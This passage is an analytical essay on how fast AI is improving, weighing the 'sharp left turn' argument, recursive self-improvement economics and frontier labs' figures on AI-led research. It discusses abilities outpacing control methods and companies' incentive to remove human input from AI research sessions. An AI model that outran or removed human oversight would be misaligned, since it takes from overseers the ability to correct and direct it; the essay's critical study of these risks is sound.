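The share of firms using AI can't exceed 100%, so an S-curve is a better guide than a doubling time. A logistic curve through the two figures would reach half of all firms around the start of 2030. Electric motors took about two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half, and on the same kind of curve AI use is growing about two and a half times as fast. The comparison is loose, because a firm counts as a user if a few employees use a chatbot, whereas a factory had to install motors to raise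 its share. Two survey results four percentage points apart are also weak evidence for a curve.

McKinsey's survey, also from August 2026, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and tax, the same share as a year before. Over that year, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. The flat 37% gives no sign that earnings are following anything like a four-month doubling, although the total effect may have grown, because the question would miss larger gains at companies that had already reported an effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of delay.

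### Higher rate, rising rate or jump

AI is improving faster than earlier technologies if we compare what the best models can do in software with what other technologies do in their own fields.

| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Average technology | 4 years |
| Share of US firms using AI | 2.3 years |
| Computing per dollar after 1944 | 18 months |
| AI time horizon since 2019 | 6.5 months |
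| AI training compute | 5 months |
| AI time horizon, later readings | 4 months |

The known errors are too small to close the gap between the doubling times of METR's horizon and computing power. METR's full series covers about 12 doublings, and a 2.3-fold error in the first or last horizon would add or remove only about one. The doubling time would still be around seven months, less than half of computing's. But there is no common unit for comparing the value of a doubling of the horizon with that of a doubling of computing power. The evidence of faster improvement is clearest for AI methods and prices, where both sides of the comparison are measured by cost. The evidence doesn't show faster improvement in the chips themselves. AI use at work is spreading quickly compared with the spread of factory motors, but far more slowly than the models are improving.

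Fair evidence also suggests that the rate rose once, around 2024, since both METR's horizons and Epoch's index grew faster afterwards. This rise resembles the break in computing's growth rate in the 1940s more than a steady acceleration. Part of it may be an effect of METR's easy region and of the index's scale. Hyperbolic growth would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, but later estimates of about four months are no shorter than METR's 89 days. Anthropic's figures may show a second rise, but unlike the first, it would rest on a single company's data.

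The case for a jump rests on Claude Mythos Preview. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they keep moving further above the old trend. Including the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9. However, if the chart dates unreleased models by when the company finished them and older models by when they were released, the newest points are too early and the line looks too steep. A three-month difference at 14 points a year would add 3.5 points, which could explain part of the speed-up but not all.

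Marcus doubts that Mythos was much of a jump, since it was not far off the trend on Epoch's index. It certainly could not match the jumps that AI Impacts counted in ships and bombs, because at one doubling every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold gain. Public models released after Mythos should help show whether it was a jump or the rate of progress has risen. If they run parallel to the old trend at a higher level, it was a jump, and if they keep moving further above that trend, the rate has risen.

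## Whether AI changes how progress is made

AI can improve faster simply because companies spend more on it. A bigger change would be for AI to take over the research that produces better AI. Some people expect this because of what happened in human evolution, and others because better AI could speed up AI research, which would improve AI further.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" for a change he expects in AI. A system's abilities would improve abruptly across many fields at once, and the methods for controlling it would not keep up. He compares this to human history, in which people went from the first farms to spacecraft with much the same brains.

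A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, only a threefold difference. On Soares's side of the argument, this suggests that modestly improving a mind can enormously increase what it can do. If so, AI's abilities could leap even while the computing power used to train it grows smoothly.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope explains the human leap differently. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes carry over to the next generation. Culture let people pass on part of what they had learned. Brains had been learning quickly all along, so they did not suddenly have to become better at it.

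Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or 631 million seconds. One person then makes about 1.26 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. If one ten-thousandth of this learning is passed on, culture makes 126,000 updates for every genetic one, which Pope rounds to 100,000.

Pope's arithmetic is right, but it treats an update in a brain and a generation of selection as steps of equal size. One update may record only where someone left a cup, while selection acts on many genetic differences across a whole population. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably more informative, but he has no measurement of either. The table shows how much the answer depends on the relative size of the two steps.

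| Share of learning that survives | Culture's lead if a generation of selection equals one update | Culture's lead if it equals 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.26 million | 1,260 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 | 126 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 | 1.3 |

Culture changes faster than biology in every case, though only barely in one. Pope's figure falls within the range of 10,000 to 10 million that Hawking's estimates imply for useful information, but both depend on a guess about how much learning is worth keeping. Perreault's measurements of artefacts and territory show much smaller differences. Pope gives a good reason to expect culture to change much faster than genes, but no reliable estimate of how much faster.

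The long delay before stone tools improved is a harder problem for him. If culture produced the leap by preventing the loss of learned knowledge, change should have sped up soon after toolmakers began learning from one another. Perhaps early toolmakers passed on too little. But then something had to improve how knowledge was passed on, and better brains are an obvious candidate. This revives part of Soares's argument, since a small gain in ability could have been what allowed knowledge to accumulate.

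### Whether AI training wastes learning too

Pope mainly argues that AI training has no comparable waste to end. Developers put a large share of their computing into a few big models, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change in design. So he thinks AI has already had the benefit that culture brought to humans.

He grants that developers train each new model from scratch, which throws away the computing used for earlier ones. But this loss is small if computing grows fast. If each model uses k times as much computing as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/(k − 1) as much as the newest. That is a quarter with fivefold growth and a ninth with tenfold growth. Even if developers could reuse all of it, they would gain far less than the billionfold difference between a brain's updates and the steps of selection.

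However, AI training may be wasteful in other ways. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that by some measures language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, judged by the computation a brain performs by adulthood. That gap is as large as the one Pope finds between culture and genes. It leaves room for a leap in efficiency, though no single discovery would necessarily close it. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, the gap would close in ten to eleven years.

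Models also keep little of what they learn while people use them. An agent may spend hours learning to use a company's software, but the next copy has to start again unless someone saved the first one's notes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI might discover how to let models keep learning during use, which could quickly broaden their abilities. Such a discovery would resemble the start of human culture more closely than anything in current training does. But companies can already train new models on records of how people used the old ones, so they may have recovered some of this lost learning without causing a leap in ability.

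Pope thinks progress could still accelerate rapidly if AI speeds up AI research or gathers its own training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to prepare for, because researchers can already experiment with weaker versions of both.

### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argues that evolution wasn't selecting for general intelligence for most of the history of life, because other traits usually did more to help organisms leave descendants. Chimpanzees, for example, became good at the tasks of chimpanzee life, and humans outdo them by much less at those tasks than at engineering. Christiano thinks that once selection did favour general intelligence in our ancestors, it grew quickly but continuously. That growth would look like a jump on a chart covering 500 million years but like a curve on a chart of the last few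 million.

AI developers have wanted useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects no similar change of direction in AI. His account of evolution is plausible but hard to test, because fossils don't directly show when selection for intelligence began or how strong it was.

His claim about AI is also open to question, because developers have changed what they train models to do. Early language models mainly learned to predict text. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), more recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This change may help explain why AI's measured progress sped up around 2024. If so, it helped nearly double the growth of Epoch's index, which is far less than the leap Soares expects.

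The human case shows that a leap is possible, but the reasons for it may not apply to AI. The effect of AI on AI research is easier to study because it is already happening.

### When research feedback can sustain itself

Engineers already use computers to design better computers, but they remain in charge of the chip-design software. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could take over more of the work and might eventually replace the engineers. AI companies can also use better software in their research almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

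When AI helps improve AI, progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI systems that do research and make the next generation twice as good. If that generation makes its successor only 1.5 times as good, and later improvements keep shrinking, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. Acceleration continues only if each improvement in AI raises research output by more than the next improvement requires.

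Economists measure the return to research with a number, r, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when both are growing steadily. If efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, r is 1.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers also make discoveries twice as fast, efficiency A follows the hyperbolic equation that economists have fitted to world output,

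dA/dt = aA^(1+b), with b = 1 − 1/r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 89% |
| 1.9 | 72% |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, all very uncertain. They calculate that at such values, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. The equation above gives 1.7 to 4.9 years if efficiency initially triples each year, so their calculation seems to assume a faster start.

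### How chips and experiments limit the loop

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. If useful tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer and fewer of them. In that case, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. If small tests can predict what will work in large models, computing is a much weaker limit. The evidence on how large tests need to be is mixed. Final training runs can also take three months or more, however quickly AI plans them.

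Better methods may not help without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability C depends on methods A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Improving the methods tenfold changes nothing until the company also adds chips.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency almost doubles, but making the cheaper process cheaper still would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". While it lasted, it could easily look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

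Even a self-sustaining loop might accelerate only some abilities, because it requires AI to get better at AI research but not at nursing or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues consider rapid progress more likely in mathematics, software and other work whose results are easy to check. Measures based on such tasks could then rise very quickly while AI's usefulness elsewhere improved at the old pace.

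### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from AI research to technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year and the computing available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow far faster.

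By one estimate, AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort. This figure divides a 2,400% increase (25-fold growth) by a 4% increase, although percentages that far apart compound very differently. On the logarithmic scale used for darwins, the ratio is ln 25 / ln 1.04, or about 82, which is still a very large difference.

They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade. A tenfold increase wouldn't be enough, because ideas get harder to find. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century, and on this model that growth is needed just to keep up the current pace. Making the same progress ten times as fast would take ten times as much effort again, or roughly 500-fold in all.

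Even in their conservative scenario, with no software feedback loop and no growth in training runs, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade. They raise the growth required to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of 1,000.

This allowance is the weakest part of the argument, because extra thinking can't always replace an experiment. If a share s of a project's time can't be shortened and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes

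1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast.

| Share of time that can't be shortened | Overall speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if the rest is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 19.6 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

A project can become ten times as fast only if more than nine-tenths of the time it takes can be shortened. A medical trial that must follow patients for two years takes at least two years, however capable its designers are.

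MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers with almost unlimited thinking power would design much better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations. These are good answers where they apply; for example, chemists who can calculate which of ten compounds is most promising can skip nine experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that average progress is what matters, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. This is less convincing, because the average depends on how much a theorem counts compared with a drug.

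"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" considers it more likely than not that, once AI can do most research, a century's worth of technological progress will happen in a decade. It gives roughly even odds to a self-sustaining loop in which AI keeps improving AI software, but its conservative scenario doesn't depend on one.

### How much research AI does

By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work at the leading AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures.

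| Measure | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Anthropic written by Claude | November 2026 | over 90% |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | February 2026 | under 1% |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26% |
| AI workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research | November 2026 | 5.7 |

Anthropic rates its research on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads" and people provide only high-level supervision. One level lower, Claude does large parts of the work under close human direction. Over 90% of the work is at these two levels, and Anthropic found no category of work that Claude carries out fully autonomously.

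Anthropic had its own models make these ratings, so the 26% is not an independent measurement. Pistillo and colleagues take the figure as a sign that companies are increasingly leaving safety assessments and decisions about releasing models to AI. The figure doesn't show this, and elsewhere they write that people still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release models.

Extending the rise from 1% to 26% into the future is also risky. A logistic curve through the two figures would reach about 92% by February 2027, but the last tasks people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

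Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. While people remain involved, making the agents faster therefore saves little time overall. If people no longer had to respond, the sessions could run up to five times as fast, which gives companies a strong reason to remove this step.

### How good the research is

The evidence on the quality of research done by AI is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops generally have lower standards than the conferences that host them. In two case studies, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the researchers who did the original work rejected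 both papers.

AI models' research judgement may be improving. Anthropic compared models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 had won about half the time. However, this is the company's own test, and choosing the next step is easier than choosing a project worth doing.

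In September 2026, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing no improvement. The rise in OpenAI's agents' success rates by October counts against this interpretation. But people chose those tasks, so the figures show that the agents got better at carrying out research, not at choosing what to research.

### How much faster Anthropic became

In September 2026 Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. According to Zvi, the report of test results (system card) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Later estimates were higher, but the last increase, to METR's estimate of 1.9 times, came from including unreleased models, so it doesn't prove that progress was still accelerating that autumn.

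According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain. If the pace doubled, for example, AI would have raised it by 80% of its earlier level and other causes by 20%. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of AI's contribution came from people using it as an assistant rather than from AI working alone.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments, and may spend some of the time saved on less valuable work.

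Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing a report by her colleagues, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended removing evidence from the report, saying the evidence could show competitors how to go faster.

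### Whether the loop is strong enough

A company can double its pace without reaching a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the field is by multiplying three quantities. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Epoch's index rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit rise in efficiency on the logarithmic scale, so one point takes about 0.15 units of efficiency (1 / 6.5). With a return of 1, research effort has to rise by the same amount. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% to produce the next.

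One estimate of what each point contributes comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out in early 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087), well below 15%.

Even this 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and labour is only one part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the total by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is about 3% per point.

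But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. The central estimates of the return to research that Chan and colleagues cite range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.2, each point has to add only 13%, and at 1.9 only 8%, so a 9% gain per point would be enough at the highest estimate. The finding that the loop is still too weak is therefore only a reasonable best guess. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the gain per point has been rising.

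Their finding is compatible with METR's. If L is the product of the three quantities and other research inputs keep growing as before, progress in methods eventually settles at

1 / (1 − L)

times the pace it would have without the loop. At 9% per point, L is 0.56 and methods improve 2.3 times as fast. At 3%, L is 0.19 and they improve 1.2 times as fast. In both cases the acceleration stops once progress reaches its new pace.

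METR's figure of 1.9 would require a stronger loop than either. Suppose better methods had been tripling efficiency each year while training compute grew fivefold. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about 3.2 times as fast as before for the whole index to rise 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused all of that speedup in methods, L would be about 0.7. It would be about 0.8 if METR's upper figure of 3 were right, and both values are below 1.

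Some of the gain may also be hard to repeat. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by internal AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this growth can't continue for long. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

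### How far the process has changed

AI has changed how companies carry out research more than how they decide what to research. Agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people set the goals and approve large training runs and releases. This is only part of what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, because AI agents generate and test variants but people still choose the target.

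AI has changed how progress is made, but less than culture did when it began to accumulate. Culture gave people a new way to preserve improvements, whereas AI agents keep theirs in the code, data and models that human researchers were already using. AI agents have made that existing process faster. This could still matter a great deal, as the printing press did when it sped up the copying of written text.

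The clearest sign of a deeper change would be research that kept accelerating while a company's staff and stock of chips stayed the same. Both have been growing quickly, so nobody has been able to observe this. Companies could help by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also propose an easier test, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If extra researchers would help little without extra chips, then millions of AI researchers on the same chips would help much less than one might expect from their number.
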